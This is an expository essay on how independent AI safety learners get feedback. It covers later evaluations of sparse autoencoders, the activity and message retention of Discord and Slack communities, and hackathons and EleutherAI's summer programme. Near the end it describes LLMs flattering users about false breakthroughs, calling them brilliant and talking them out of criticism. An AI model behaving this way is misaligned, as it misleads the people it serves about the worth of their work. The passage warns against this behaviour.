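The paper's first page supports Biderman on the main point. Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs all list EleutherAI as an affiliation, while only Sharkey lists Apollo. But Cunningham also lists MATS, Ewart also lists the Bristol AI Safety Centre, and Huben lists none. EleutherAI's publications pages also include the paper.

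The question was fair, though. A university affiliation usually means that the institution employs or teaches the author, whereas EleutherAI volunteers can choose whether to use its name. This can help independent learners who have no other institution to list on a paper, but it also lets a group present volunteers' work to funders. A sentence about what the group contributed would therefore be fair to everyone involved.

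### What later tests found

Sparse autoencoders became a popular research tool, and researchers later tested them much more thoroughly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. Its two lead authors were independent researchers, and their co-authors included Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who had also discussed the 2023 experiments.

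The basic design, which was close to the 2023 group's, did worse than other designs on five of the eight measures. It was the worst at preserving the original model's predictions, the same problem that had raised perplexity from 25 to 40. But with a large dictionary and many features active at once, it was the best at finding a single feature that identified a given concept.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that autoencoders that copied activations more accurately, with the same number of active features, were not reliably more useful. One newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, copied activations slightly less well but came first on five measures. Riggs and Ewart had noticed part of this problem in 2023. They pointed out that the original activations copy themselves perfectly, so a perfect copy doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found good features. They wanted a clean measure of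 interpretability but didn't yet have one.

A further problem is absorption, in which a specific feature responds in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for words beginning with "s" might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason. Something related seems to occur in the 2023 paper, where the apostrophe feature did not respond to some apostrophes, and other features responded to those in words such as "I'll" and "don't". The team reported this but did not measure how common such gaps were.

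*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and sets out what counts as weak or strong evidence for different claims. A description based only on the examples that activate a feature most strongly is weak evidence of the feature's meaning. The evidence is stronger if the description predicts the feature's activity on unseen text, and stronger still if that text includes misleading near-matches. By this standard, the 2023 paper's automated scores were moderate evidence. Riggs's comparison of mathematical and financial dollar signs was closer to strong evidence, but only for one feature.

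The most worrying test in the survey uses a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. In several experiments, autoencoders trained on such models got overall interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A good score may therefore reflect patterns in the text or the model's structure more than what the model learned. The 2023 team had compared its results with random directions inside a trained model, but did not report a comparison with an untrained one.

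The early work's method for editing features holds up well. When researchers edit a feature, they can accidentally measure the damage caused by the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the model's activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the feature to the original activations, which keeps the copying error out of the comparison. The 2023 team had used essentially this formula in its experiment with names. It isolates the effect of the edit, although the model may normally produce the same behaviour by another route.

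Simple methods that use labelled examples have also been hard to beat. In one experiment covered by the survey, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for a similar method using autoencoder features. The two methods edited different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposed comparing autoencoders with dictionaries built from labelled concepts for the same task.

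One version of the 2023 group's paper did compare the autoencoder with two methods that use labels, one of which Belrose had helped develop. When each was used to erase a concept from a model, the autoencoder disturbed the model's other predictions less. But the group's main interpretability scores came from comparisons with methods that, like the autoencoder, used no labels.

Researchers at EleutherAI have since argued, in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, that a score based on a written description mixes up the quality of the feature with the quality of the description. Cunningham had already come across an example in 2023. GPT-4 described one feature as detecting dollar signs, but the feature also responded to pounds and euros. The description scored 0.38, and Cunningham thought a broader one would have scored higher.

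Informal checks of sparse autoencoders have continued. In a short forum post, *StefanHex's Shortform*, StefanHex described a weekend experiment with k-means, an old method that sorts data into clusters. It accounted for 72–87% of the variation in a model's activations, about as much as basic autoencoders did. Josh Engels and Adam Karvonen, SAEBench's lead author, found errors in the original version, mainly in how it defined the variation explained. StefanHex corrected the result, named them both, and concluded that it was evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders.

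## Interpretability servers and alignment Slacks: why some are active and others fall quiet

The people who worked on sparse autoencoders found commenters on a server where experienced interpretability researchers were already active. Many independent learners want something else, such as a place that accepts beginners' questions, or a group of people who use the same software or take the same course. Many of these communities exist, but some are almost silent, and membership size is a poor guide to which ones.

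### A server for people without a project

At AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on research projects, 46 people once named the same interpretability project as their first choice. Many people who wanted to work on interpretability did not get in. The organiser, Linda Linsefors, said a lack of project proposals was one of the main bottlenecks. In 2023 a researcher called Victor responded by opening the Mech Interp Discord, where people could propose projects and form teams themselves.

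In the announcement, *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects*, Victor welcomed people who doubted they were good enough to take part. Victor thought anyone with basic computer science skills could probably learn the rest along the way, with guidance from other researchers on the server. Neel Nanda had already published a list of 200 open problems in the field, and Victor wanted the people who had applied to the camp to work on them.

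A commenter asked why these people couldn't use EleutherAI's server, which had busy interpretability channels. Someone replied that EleutherAI's server was good for keeping up with the field, but small projects needed a smaller and more dedicated community. Victor agreed that small projects weren't happening there. EleutherAI also discouraged beginners' questions, whereas Victor wanted people to share learning resources and get advice. Victor would count the separate server as a success if it led to a few extra projects, even if it then died out and the teams moved to private chats.

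Cunningham's thread on sparse autoencoders grew into its own channel at EleutherAI that same year, which soon made the claim about small projects look too pessimistic. But Cunningham's team had more support than most beginners, so its success is weak evidence of how a beginner's project would have done. The objection about beginners' questions was stronger, because EleutherAI itself stated the rule about them.

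About three years later, Victor and Burny, who now ran the server together in their free time, asked for money to revive it. They reported more than 3,000 members but said it had "never been very active" for the number of people lurking. They wanted to lead projects, hold hackathons, keep the reading group going, and produce a newsletter, a wiki and explanatory videos. They estimated that this would cost $100,000 to $180,000 if both worked full-time for a year, or $18,000 to $40,000 part-time.

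They also said the plan could fail because people might ignore the new events, or because the server might become busy with the wrong people and still produce no good research. The second possibility is easy to forget when comparing communities, but a thousand messages a week about AI news won't help someone who needs an experiment reviewed. None of their proposed activities was specifically for reading members' write-ups, although a project leader would presumably read their team's work.

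In March 2026, Alignment Ecosystem Development nevertheless rated this server "very active" in its directory. The rating and the organisers' complaint may both be fair. If 50 of the 3,000 members posted every day, the server would look lively to a visitor even though more than 98% of members were silent. The organisers were also asking for money to fix the problem, which gave them some reason to emphasise it.

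Still, I would trust the organisers more than the rating on this question, because they see the server every day.

 

When the directory was new, plex, in *A living document of AI safety communities*, warned that many of its descriptions were incomplete or outdated.

A newcomer can reasonably expect members of the Mech Interp Discord to tolerate a basic question and offer a reading group or project to join. Someone who posts finished results has less reason to expect feedback, because the organisers don't promise reviews and most of the 3,000 people who could reply have apparently never done so regularly.

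### Why questions about a shared tool get answers

The Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack formed around software. One of its main tools is TransformerLens, a library for examining what happens inside language models. Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and trying to do independent research.

In the library's public description, Nanda asks users to report specific problems on GitHub and to use Slack for longer discussions, such as getting a maintainer's opinion before making a large contribution. Nanda also invites people to share their projects on Slack.

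Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features that sparse autoencoders find, divides requests differently. Its *Support & Contact* page recommends Slack for quick questions, GitHub for bugs and longer requests, and email for collaborations or anything private. Neither project offers to review users' research, though Nanda's invitation comes close.

Some public forum comments by Joseph Bloom, who worked on Neuronpedia, show why a question about a tool is so much easier to answer. They deal with the same kinds of request that come up on Discord and Slack. When someone wanted to download Neuronpedia's data automatically, Bloom pasted a message that a colleague had written for somebody else. The solution was to add a few characters to the web address. Bloom then suggested the Slack for similar questions.

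That answer took almost no work because it already existed, and a wrong one would have done little harm. The maintainers also benefit, since they learn from recurring questions what to add to the instructions.

Bloom responded very differently to a research post about training sparse autoencoders on OthelloGPT, a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The post concluded that the method might miss most of a model's interesting features. Bloom asked how well the model performed when the autoencoder's copy of its activations replaced the real ones. Bloom also suspected that too many features were active at once (about 122), questioned two choices in the autoencoder's design, and thought the conclusion went too far because the model might represent the game using concepts the author hadn't looked for.

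Bloom's long comment required experience with autoencoders, including some that Bloom and a colleague had trained on the same model. The post's author could reasonably disagree with parts of the comment, whereas no one can reasonably disagree about whether a web address works. But Bloom admitted not having read the post closely and apologised for any points it had already covered.

A shared tool can also make research easier to check. If a learner uses a standard library, a volunteer who knows it can skip the familiar code and look at what is new. A learner who writes everything from scratch may learn more, but gives the volunteer much more to read. Bloom said something similar about Neuronpedia, where adding other people's autoencoders would usually take a week or two, but perhaps only days if an autoencoder closely resembled those already on the site.

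### The AI Alignment Slack after AI Safety Support closed

Andrei Alexandru created the AI Alignment Slack, a general workspace for people interested in AI safety. People often associate it with AI Safety Support, an Australian organisation that helped newcomers to the field. In a late 2020 introduction to its work, AI Safety Support said it hadn't created the Slack but was helping it grow.

The organisation used the workspace alongside its Discussion Days, online events with a talk and small-group conversations about current research. One channel was for continuing the discussion afterwards and another for questions to the latest speaker, so someone with a question about a talk had an obvious place to ask it and others there who had just heard it. Other channels covered introductions, study partners, graduate school applications and particular research fields.

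AI Safety Support closed in July 2023, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* entry. JJ Hepburn, who ran it, was burnt out, and the organisation had run out of money while waiting for a grant decision. Under the announcement, *Shutting Down AI Safety Support*, someone asked if the Slack would continue. According to the reply, there was no need to close it. Moderating it had not been much of a burden, the reply added, but it could be done better, and it would be good if someone else took over.

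The Slack was still running in spring 2026. One version of the directory lists it near the bottom, just after a group of inactive communities, which could make it look closed. Alignment Ecosystem Development put it first in another 2026 version. Both versions label it "very active".

It is less clear who looks after the workspace now. A chat community can evidently outlast the organisation behind it, since members can go on talking as long as someone deals with spam and keeps the invitation link working. The Discussion Days were harder to replace because someone had to find speakers and run each event.

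The response to a newcomer's post in such a large workspace probably depends on the channel. Any friendly newcomer can answer an introduction or a request for a study partner, but a technical result needs someone from the right field. You can't tell from the workspace's total membership how many of those people read the relevant channel.

### Workspaces for people on the same course

Some of the most promising workspaces for beginners, such as BlueDot Impact's busy Slack, aren't open to everyone. ARENA, which teaches the programming skills needed for AI safety research, has a Slack whose members share its course material. A commenter on *What are all the AI Alignment and AI Safety Communication Hubs?* said that AI Safety Camp also has Slack channels for its participants. The commenter had heard of research groups with their own servers and suggested contacting them directly to show an interest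 in their work.

These workspaces share some advantages with groups built around a tool. If thirty people are doing the same exercise, one of them has probably just solved the problem another is stuck on. Everyone has read the same introductory material, so questions need less explanation. BlueDot's facilitators are also there and know what participants have covered so far.

The advantage is weaker once a participant starts an original project. Other students may be willing to read the work, but they are likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge. And the people who most need feedback may not have access, because they didn't get a place on the course.

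### Why the accountability Slack failed

The AI Safety Accountability Programme was meant to help people keep going while they prepared for a career in the field. In *Getting started*, Callum explains that the idea came from a few weeks in Berkeley in 2022 at MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp. Being surrounded by people with similar goals had been very motivating, and Callum hoped a Slack workspace could recreate some of that.

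Members were supposed to post short updates, perhaps every two weeks, on what they had read, written or applied for. They could also fill in a form to join a member directory, and browse a table of small accountability groups to find one that suited them. The founder argued that a separate workspace would do this better than the study-partner channel in the AI Alignment Slack, where accountability was only a side interest.

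The founder later called the experiment mostly unsuccessful and gave two reasons. First, the group had no single shared focus, such as TransformerLens or ARENA's course material. Second, the founder had designed the workspace and its features from the top down, when they should have developed from what members wanted.

The table compares the accountability group with the others. The last column is partly a guess based on each group's purpose, because none of them has published how many posts get replies.

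| Community | Who joins | What members gather around | What a newcomer's post can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mech Interp Discord | Anyone interested, including beginners | Projects and a reading group | Advice on getting started, perhaps a project to join |
| Open Source Mechanistic Interpretability Slack | People who use or build the tools | TransformerLens, Neuronpedia and other software | Quick help with the software, less certain comment on research |
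| AI Alignment Slack | Anyone interested in AI safety | Many subjects, with separate channels | Very different responses depending on the channel |
| BlueDot and ARENA workspaces | People connected with the course | Shared lessons and exercises | Help from people who know the same material |
| AI Safety Accountability Programme | People preparing to work in AI safety | Updates on personal goals | Encouragement, but little reason to examine the work |

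The first reason fits most of these cases. An update such as "I finished two chapters" gives other members little to respond to, especially if they are studying something else. An error in TransformerLens matters to everyone who uses the library. The Mech Interp Discord is in between, because its members share a subject but may work on different models and questions.

The AI Alignment Slack is the main exception, since it has no single focus but is apparently very active. Its size may make up for the lack of focus. The Slack has thousands of members, so a channel for one research field can still have enough people to keep a conversation going, while a small group that tries to cover everything may have only one person interested in each subject.

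A single focus doesn't keep a community active by itself, either. The directory's inactive communities include a Discord server for participants in the AI Alignment Awards, a research contest, and one for Visible Thoughts, a bounty for building a dataset of annotated stories. Both had a clear but temporary purpose. Groups built around software or a recurring course have a steady supply of things to discuss, because software keeps producing new errors and each round of a course brings new students.

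The founder's second reason is less convincing. BlueDot decides what its participants study and whom to invite, yet its workspace is very active. Victor asked members of the Mech Interp Discord to propose their own projects and offered to hand over the server to a better organiser, but it still became a place where most people lurk. EleutherAI's revival under Biderman also began with its leadership.

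The accountability group's design may have failed because the forms and directories created work for members before they had much reason to talk. Courses also require a lot of work, but participants get lessons in return. Five communities are too few to settle the matter, and the explanation comes from a founder looking back on one failure.

People may also ask each other fewer questions because they can ask an LLM. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, fell 76.5% in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 25,566 in December 2024. The paper cautions that AI isn't the only cause, and gives Yahoo Answers, which closed in 2021, as an example of an earlier decline.

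If chat communities have lost questions in the same way, they have probably lost the easy technical ones first. That would free some of the helpers' time but also remove the small exchanges through which newcomers get to know people. We can't tell from the Mech Interp Discord whether this happened, because it opened after ChatGPT's release and its organisers say it was never very active. The accountability group had a different problem, because its members didn't join mainly for technical answers.

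### What happens to old messages

Even a good answer may be hard to find a few months later. According to Slack's *Usage limits for free workspaces* page, members of a free workspace can view and search only the last 90 days of messages. Slack permanently deletes messages after a year, and workspace owners can choose to delete everything after 90 days. If a helper explains in January why a learner's comparison is unfair, the learner can't look up the explanation in June unless the workspace has moved to a paid plan.

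Slack began deleting messages more than a year old from free workspaces on 26 August 2024. Before that, a group that upgraded could recover its whole history, but now it can recover only the past year. Slack's *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces* says that nobody can restore a deleted message.

Many large volunteer groups cannot realistically pay for Slack. Its cheapest paid plan costs $7.25 per user per month when billed annually, or $174,000 a year at full price for 2,000 members. That is about two-fifths of the $425,000 that AI Safety Support had received in total from three funders by July 2022. Slack offers free or discounted upgrades to eligible non-profits, but an informal group may not qualify.

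Special arrangements can also end suddenly. On 16 June 2025, Kubernetes (2025), a large open-source software project, told its community that Slack would move its workspace to the standard free plan on 20 June, after a decade of support. *Actions to take before Slack downgrades* urged people to copy important files and pinned posts elsewhere. The project kept archives of its public channels but couldn't archive private ones. Slack then reversed its decision, and the workspace kept its status.

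According to Slack's *Export your workspace data*, only owners and administrators can export messages, and on the free plan they normally get public channels only. The export contains links to files but not the files themselves, and Slack leaves out anything more than a year old. An administrator who exported the public channels every few months could keep most of the written discussion. But newcomers would benefit only if someone published it, and the people who wrote the messages may not have agreed to that.

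Discord is better than Slack at keeping old conversations. New members can usually scroll back through a channel's whole history, although *Discord Unveiled* (2025), which describes a large collection of public Discord messages, notes that some servers delete old ones. Finding an answer is harder for people who don't already know which server to join, because search engines don't normally index Discord conversations.

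*Publicly Indexed Chat Logs*, a user's request on Discord's support forum, illustrates the problem. Bob asks for help with a software issue, and Alice solves it. Mariana later has the same issue but can't find Alice's answer through a search engine, so somebody has to explain it again.

Server administrators can partly solve this with Answer Overflow, a tool that makes questions from Discord help channels searchable on Google, according to its Ecosyste.ms description. This works well for technical questions, but people may be less willing to criticise a beginner's experiment if the conversation will appear next to the beginner's name in search results.

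*A Party That Never Stops* (2025), a study of friendships on Discord, describes a preview mode that lets people look around servers in Discord's directory before joining. Visitors can read the channels administrators have opened, but can't see private channels and may not know they exist. For a learner choosing between servers, reading recent replies for ten minutes is probably more useful than any activity rating.

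A channel isn't private just because Google can't search it. *Discord Unveiled* includes messages from as far back as 2015, well before the researchers began collecting them. A learner can't safely assume that a post in a public channel will either disappear or last.

In its guidance for owners of free *Slack* workspaces, the University of Michigan suggests copying important messages into a document. An independent learner should do this as soon as a useful reply arrives. The notes should include the objection, the date, who raised it, and the version of the code or draft they saw. Without the version, the learner may be unable to tell later whether the criticism still applies.

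The learner can also record what they changed in response, which makes it easier to thank people accurately in a paper and keeps two helpers from spending time on the same mistake. If the answer concerns a bug in shared software, a GitHub issue is a better permanent record than a chat message because other users can find it. For comments on research, the learner can write up the point in their own words, but should ask before publishing anything that someone said in a private channel or direct message.

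## Adding scheduled review: feedback events, hackathons and a summer programme

When a learner posts a result in an open channel, the right person may not see it or have time to read it. AI Safety Support, Apart Research and EleutherAI have tried to make review depend less on chance by asking experienced people to set time aside in advance. AI Safety Support invited them to a video call, Apart recruits them as hackathon judges, and EleutherAI has them supervise beginners on summer projects.

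### Ninety minutes with one project

AI Safety Support planned its feedback events to replace some of the casual discussion that independent researchers miss. As Lorenz describes the format, a researcher or team would briefly present their work and then discuss it freely with the other participants, all on a call of about 90 minutes. People could leave whenever they liked, and a break after 45 minutes would make leaving less awkward. AI Safety Support would set the date, invite people from a mailing list and run the event, so presenters wouldn't have to ask anyone for a favour.

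The organisers thought the first event went well. The presenters found it encouraging, and there was a lot of back-and-forth. One participant was tired of reading and "hungry for discussions". Another couldn't come regularly because of the time it took. Lorenz doesn't mention whether the presenters changed anything in their project afterwards.

The main difficulty was that participants supplied most of the value. Before giving up their time, they needed some confidence in the project and the people behind it. They also needed to believe the others on the call would ask advanced questions, not just request explanations. AI Safety Support therefore particularly wanted people who already knew the field.

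This diagnosis is convincing. Six experts on a 90-minute call spend a combined nine hours on one project. One expert could read a short paper closely in less time and also look at the code, which nobody can do properly while listening to a talk. The event is worth the experts' time only if they also enjoy or learn from each other's company, so each has a reason to wait and see who else is coming. Screening the projects might have reassured them, but Lorenz doesn't describe any screening.

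It is unclear whether the events lasted. AI Safety Support's *Past events* list doesn't include them, but it stops in April 2021, so they may have come later. They presumably ended by July 2023, when the organisation closed.

AI Safety Support had more obvious success with its Discussion Days, which it held three times in the summer of 2020 and then regularly until March 2021. These included a talk, so participants got something out of them even if nobody needed their advice. Some of its larger gatherings also helped people find readers. After an online meeting in May 2020, one participant reported that another had offered to comment on drafts. Such an offer could help more than the meeting, because the same person can read the next version.

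A feedback event gives a presenter an audience that has agreed to listen and enough time to clear up misunderstandings. It does little for someone whose project isn't yet good enough to attract experts or for a beginner who wants to attend and learn.

### A weekend's work and a panel of judges

Apart Research, a remote AI safety organisation, had run 45 hackathons by November 2025, where teams usually have a weekend to do a small research project and write a report. Teams can work online or at a local venue, and in *Apart Sprints* the organisation promises live question-and-answer sessions on the hackathon's Discord.

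A hackathon gives reviewers a deadline too. For one hackathon on AI's risks to society, Apart Research made reports due at 4 a.m. Central European time on Monday and scheduled the awards for 5 p.m. on Wednesday, which gave the judges 61 hours. Electric Sheep and Apart Research promised that expert judges would review every submission to their June 2026 *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, which no one can promise for work posted in an open chat channel.

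The judges usually work in the field. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of more than 40 people from biosecurity and AI safety organisations. Teams submit a short write-up, with code and data where relevant, and the judges score it on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. The organisers also check submissions for dangerous information before publishing them, whereas EleutherAI mostly relies on its members' judgement in everyday chat.

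The organisers expected more than 100 teams. If 100 submitted reports and three judges read each one, every judge would score seven or eight. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues don't say how many people actually read each report, or how long each reader spends on it.

A judge who knows the literature can assess novelty, impact and clarity from the write-up. Rigour is harder to assess because mistakes may be in the code. Scoring novelty may also discourage teams from repeating earlier experiments, although replication is a sensible first project for a beginner and is how Cunningham and Riggs began their work on sparse autoencoders.

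Some judges are also more generous than others. At a hackathon on AI safety start-ups, described in *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*, Apart tried to correct for this with a linear mixed-effects model. In its simplest form, such a model treats each score as a sum:

sᵢⱼ = μ + qᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here s is the score that judge j gives to project i, μ is the average score, q is the project's quality, b is the judge's generosity, and ε is random error. The model estimates quality and generosity together from all the scores. If one judge usually gives 2 out of 5 and another usually gives 4, a 3 from the first is stronger evidence of quality than a 4 from the second.

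This makes the ranking fairer, but it can't correct a mistake that all the judges missed. It also needs enough scores. The start-up hackathon had 101 sign-ups but only 11 final entries, so no judge could have scored more than 11.

For a learner, written comments matter more than the ranking. Apart publishes some of them beside the projects but doesn't seem to publish figures on their length. One example, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, is 27 words long. The entry critiqued six AI policy proposals and made two of its own, for oversight of chip manufacturing and a moratorium on general AI systems. The reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and mentioned two of the problems it raised, but did not discuss either of the entry's own proposals or suggest an improvement.

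The software engineers Emanuel and colleagues studied got about 100 words of comments on an average program. One Apart judge's comment on a policy entry is about as long as a chat reply, even though the judge had agreed to review the project. We can't tell from one comment what Apart's judges usually write, and they may say more in conversation.

Help during the weekend may be more useful, because the team can still act on it. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) describes venues in Mérida and Guadalajara at the June 2026 event. Of the 106 people who registered, 65 took part, including three online. None of the participants had research experience in AI safety. They submitted 19 projects, with 6 mentors helping the teams and 12 judges assessing the work.

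Many participants arrived expecting to build a product. The organisers noticed this during a three-hour rehearsal on the first day, and mentors steered the teams towards research questions. If the participants had first heard this advice from a judge after the deadline, they would have wasted the weekend. Montalvo and colleagues organised the event, so they are hardly neutral, but the example shows why the timing of feedback matters.

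### From a hackathon entry to a supervised project

Apart Research invites promising teams to continue and, according to its *Blogpost Studio Application*, gives them about two weeks to turn their report into a blog post. Apart wants them to find the most similar earlier work, explain how theirs differs, add samples and estimate their uncertainty. It warns them against also trying to improve the method, since they would probably take on too much. Its staff then comment on the post and decide whether to admit the team to the next stage, the Studio.

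Studio participants spend about four weeks developing a research proposal. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* explains that they fill in a short progress form every week and can book feedback sessions with staff in a Discord voice channel. Apart may invite the teams with the most suitable proposals to a four-to-six-month fellowship, in which they try to produce a conference paper. Reliable participants may get to join another team even if Apart rejects their proposal.

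Someone who reads the blog post and later the proposal can check whether the team dealt with the first round of objections. That rarely happens in chat, where different people may respond to a second message.

Few participants get this far. By November 2025 Apart had counted more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports across its hackathons. It had supported 45 people in the Studio since December 2024, and 105 fellows over a longer period, with 22 peer-reviewed publications. Apart calls this a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit" and considers it an efficient use of limited resources.

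Apart's fundraising figures give some idea of what closer attention costs. A hackathon for at least 300 people cost about $12,500, or no more than $42 each. Supporting one person cost about $1,000 in the Studio and $5,000 in the fellowship, not counting free computing. Much of the difference comes from the programmes' length, and the money pays for more than feedback. But Apart, with about four full-time staff, already lacked the capacity to support all the qualified applicants.

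Some participants did very well. In *Finding Deception in Language Models*, Cam Tice, then a recent biology graduate, describes forming a team, testing an idea and presenting the findings to researchers in about 40 hours of work. Tice later founded Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation. Apart chooses stories like this when it asks for donations, so a newcomer can't infer from them what usually happens.

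Surveys have a similar weakness. In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Gelves (2026), the hub's main organiser, reports that 14 of 16 survey respondents were now trying to move into AI safety work. Gelves advises readers to treat this result with caution. People who give up a weekend for an AI safety event are probably interested already, and the survey has no comparison with similar people who did not attend.

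Hackathons suit learners who have a free weekend and can produce something quickly. They are less useful to people who need three months to collect data or who already have a result to check. Apart Research also lets researchers submit ideas directly, which may help some of these people.

### EleutherAI's first summer programme

The Summer of Open AI Research, or SOAR, began in the #off-topic channel on EleutherAI's server. People were discussing the many newcomers who wanted to contribute to projects but had no research experience. The server's usual advice to observe first didn't prepare them to join a project, so a few members decided to organise something like a hackathon. EleutherAI announced the programme in *Summer of Open Science* in July 2025, and it ran throughout August.

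The organisers had no budget and expected about 100 applications, but got more than 500 in two weeks. After what EleutherAI calls a "somewhat chaotic" review process, they accepted 142 people for 12 projects proposed by researchers from EleutherAI, Cohere, Apart and other organisations. Two projects stopped after the first week. At the end, 99 of the 142 participants (70%) were still active.

That is a good result for unpaid online work, although EleutherAI doesn't explain what it counted as active. Some teams continued for months, and at least four papers were accepted at conference workshops, with others still under submission. Most of the participants involved had not published before. Other teams produced a Python package or a website.

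The four papers have 27 authors, probably including some mentors. Even if all 27 were participants, most of the 99 people who finished would not have co-authored any of the papers. Three of the papers are fairly far from AI safety. They cover continuing piano music, compressing audio, and how models that combine images and text handle space. The fourth, on a safeguard against LLMs making things up, is close to the field.

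Participants chose to apply and the organisers selected among them, so those who finished might well have found another way into research without SOAR. One participant, a physicist, went on to MATS and thought the application had succeeded because of SOAR. This is plausible, because a finished project is better evidence than an expression of interest, but nobody knows whether the application would have succeeded anyway.

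EleutherAI had no comparison group, but it could have formed a rough one from the more than 350 people it turned away, because its chaotic selection process probably rejected some who were as good as those it accepted. Asking accepted and rejected applicants a year later what they had published would have taken little effort. In future, the organisers could choose at random among borderline applicants, which would make the comparison much fairer.

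### A smaller second year

In 2026 the organisers seem to have planned for fewer people per mentor. EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* (2026) lists 16 projects with room for 26 to 71 participants in total. Only two projects could take more than six people, whereas projects in 2025 started with about 12 on average. The 2026 programme lasted five weeks and again ran through EleutherAI's Discord.

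In one project, participants would investigate why two studies of sparse autoencoders had reached different results. They would train several autoencoders on the same small language model, changing only the random starting point, and measure how many features appeared in every run. Riggs had used a similar overlap in 2023 to support the claim of "600+" features. Gonçalo Paulo, an interpretability researcher at EleutherAI, offered to mentor one or two people who could commit at least 15 hours a week.

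A beginner who posted the same experiment in a channel would have to explain the question, the two studies and the code before anyone could judge the result. Paulo chose the question, so he already knew most of this. A mentor also has a reason to look early for mistakes that could ruin a project they care about. But like the volunteers on other EleutherAI projects, a mentor isn't an independent reviewer.

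Participants could get some comments from the other SOAR teams, since the schedule included short talks during the programme and at the end. Those teams might spot an unclear argument, but many worked on unrelated subjects such as astronomy or singing synthesis.

EleutherAI lists three workshop papers from 2026 so far. One is about searching for good inoculation prompts, which researchers add to training examples to keep a model from learning unwanted traits such as sycophancy. The other two are about astronomy. EleutherAI had expected a lower retention rate than in 2025 but gives no application or retention figures for the second year.

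SOAR is open to people without research experience, but most projects require Python and some knowledge of machine learning. Participants are expected to commit 6 to 30 hours a week, and most people with a full-time job can't manage the upper end of that range. Because mentors propose the projects, a learner with a half-finished experiment has to put it aside to take part. AI Safety Support's feedback events would have suited that learner better, since presenters brought their own work, but they depended on experts who had little reason to come.

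## AI-written research and the limits of volunteers' attention

Few members of a chat community will read a stranger's work closely, and LLMs have made such work much easier to produce. Some people who post LLM-assisted work sincerely believe they have discovered something. In 2025 a user of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* for these people.

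### A warning to people with a breakthrough

The author, who posts as eggsyntax, argues that most new scientific ideas are wrong, including those of good scientists, and that false breakthroughs made with an LLM far outnumber real ones. Eggsyntax concludes that even someone who feels confident should try to disprove their idea before asking others to look at it.

The post's warning signs include an LLM confirming the breakthrough in a long conversation, or with its memory of earlier chats turned on, and an LLM writing some of the code or mathematics. The idea may also combine several fields, such as physics and consciousness, and use words like "recursive", "fractal" or "coherence". The person may never have published peer-reviewed research on the subject, and the LLM may have told them that they are brilliant or that their doubts show the idea is sound. Ordinary independent learners often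 haven't published anything and use LLMs to write code, so the list will probably worry some people whose work is fine.

As a quick check, eggsyntax recommends giving a write-up and a prompt from the post to a different LLM, on a new account or with personalisation and memory turned off. The prompt asks how valid and novel the project is, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether the author is doing real research or only believes so. It doesn't mention that the work belongs to the person asking, because LLMs tend to reassure authors. The person should decide beforehand how much to trust the answer, and shouldn't take a critical one back to the first LLM, which will probably talk them out of believing it.

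For the next check, which takes more work, the person states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publicly records what it predicts, and runs an experiment that could prove it wrong. For example, a learner who thinks a model represents honesty along one direction could write down how much the model's answers should change after removing that direction, and how much they should change after removing a random one. The advice from eggsyntax is to finish this step before sharing a short version and asking for comments.

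Charlie Steiner objected that this was too narrow a picture of science, because researchers also make observations without a hypothesis, build equipment, and find simpler explanations for known results. Steiner thought the post might make readers feel excluded by setting standards that working scientists don't always meet, but agreed that a successful test is a good way to convince people without asking much of them. The author accepted most of this but kept the advice, because readers who had fooled themselves would assume that any exception applied to them.

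A commenter who reviews conference papers often sees results that are correct but uninteresting. The prompt doesn't include a check for importance, so a project could pass every check and still give nobody a reason to reply.

The most troubling response came from a reader who recognised their own project in the warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". They were developing a theory in the style of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, and believed the AI had only helped to organise it. They half decided that the warning didn't apply and carried on with a constant sense of dread. The experts they contacted never answered, and they didn't want to post the ideas publicly in case the ideas were good. They decided to prepare a paper for peer review, because referees would have to honestly try to evaluate it.

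The reader suspected that the experts were swamped with similar-looking nonsense. If so, their silence was no evidence against the theory. But keeping the theory private ruled out the quickest source of criticism, an open channel.

### Minutes to write, hours to refute

Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv, a public site where researchers share papers before peer review. In an interview with Singh (2025), he described a hike on which his son asked an LLM how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes they had a professional-looking paper, with figures and references but no technical content, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv.

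Moderators used to recognise many hopeless papers at a glance, because the author clearly didn't know the field's literature or methods. Now the abstract and even individual paragraphs can look reasonable, so good prose no longer suggests that the author put effort into the work. Ginsparg told Singh that the gaps often appear only when someone tries to follow the logic.

Even the person who wrote an argument can struggle to see a gap in it. One commenter under eggsyntax's post thought they had proved that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They had found a clever way to turn a hard logic problem into an easy one, but later realised that turning the easy problem's solution back into a solution to the original was as hard as the problems they were trying to avoid. A volunteer would have had to follow the whole method to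 find the gap.

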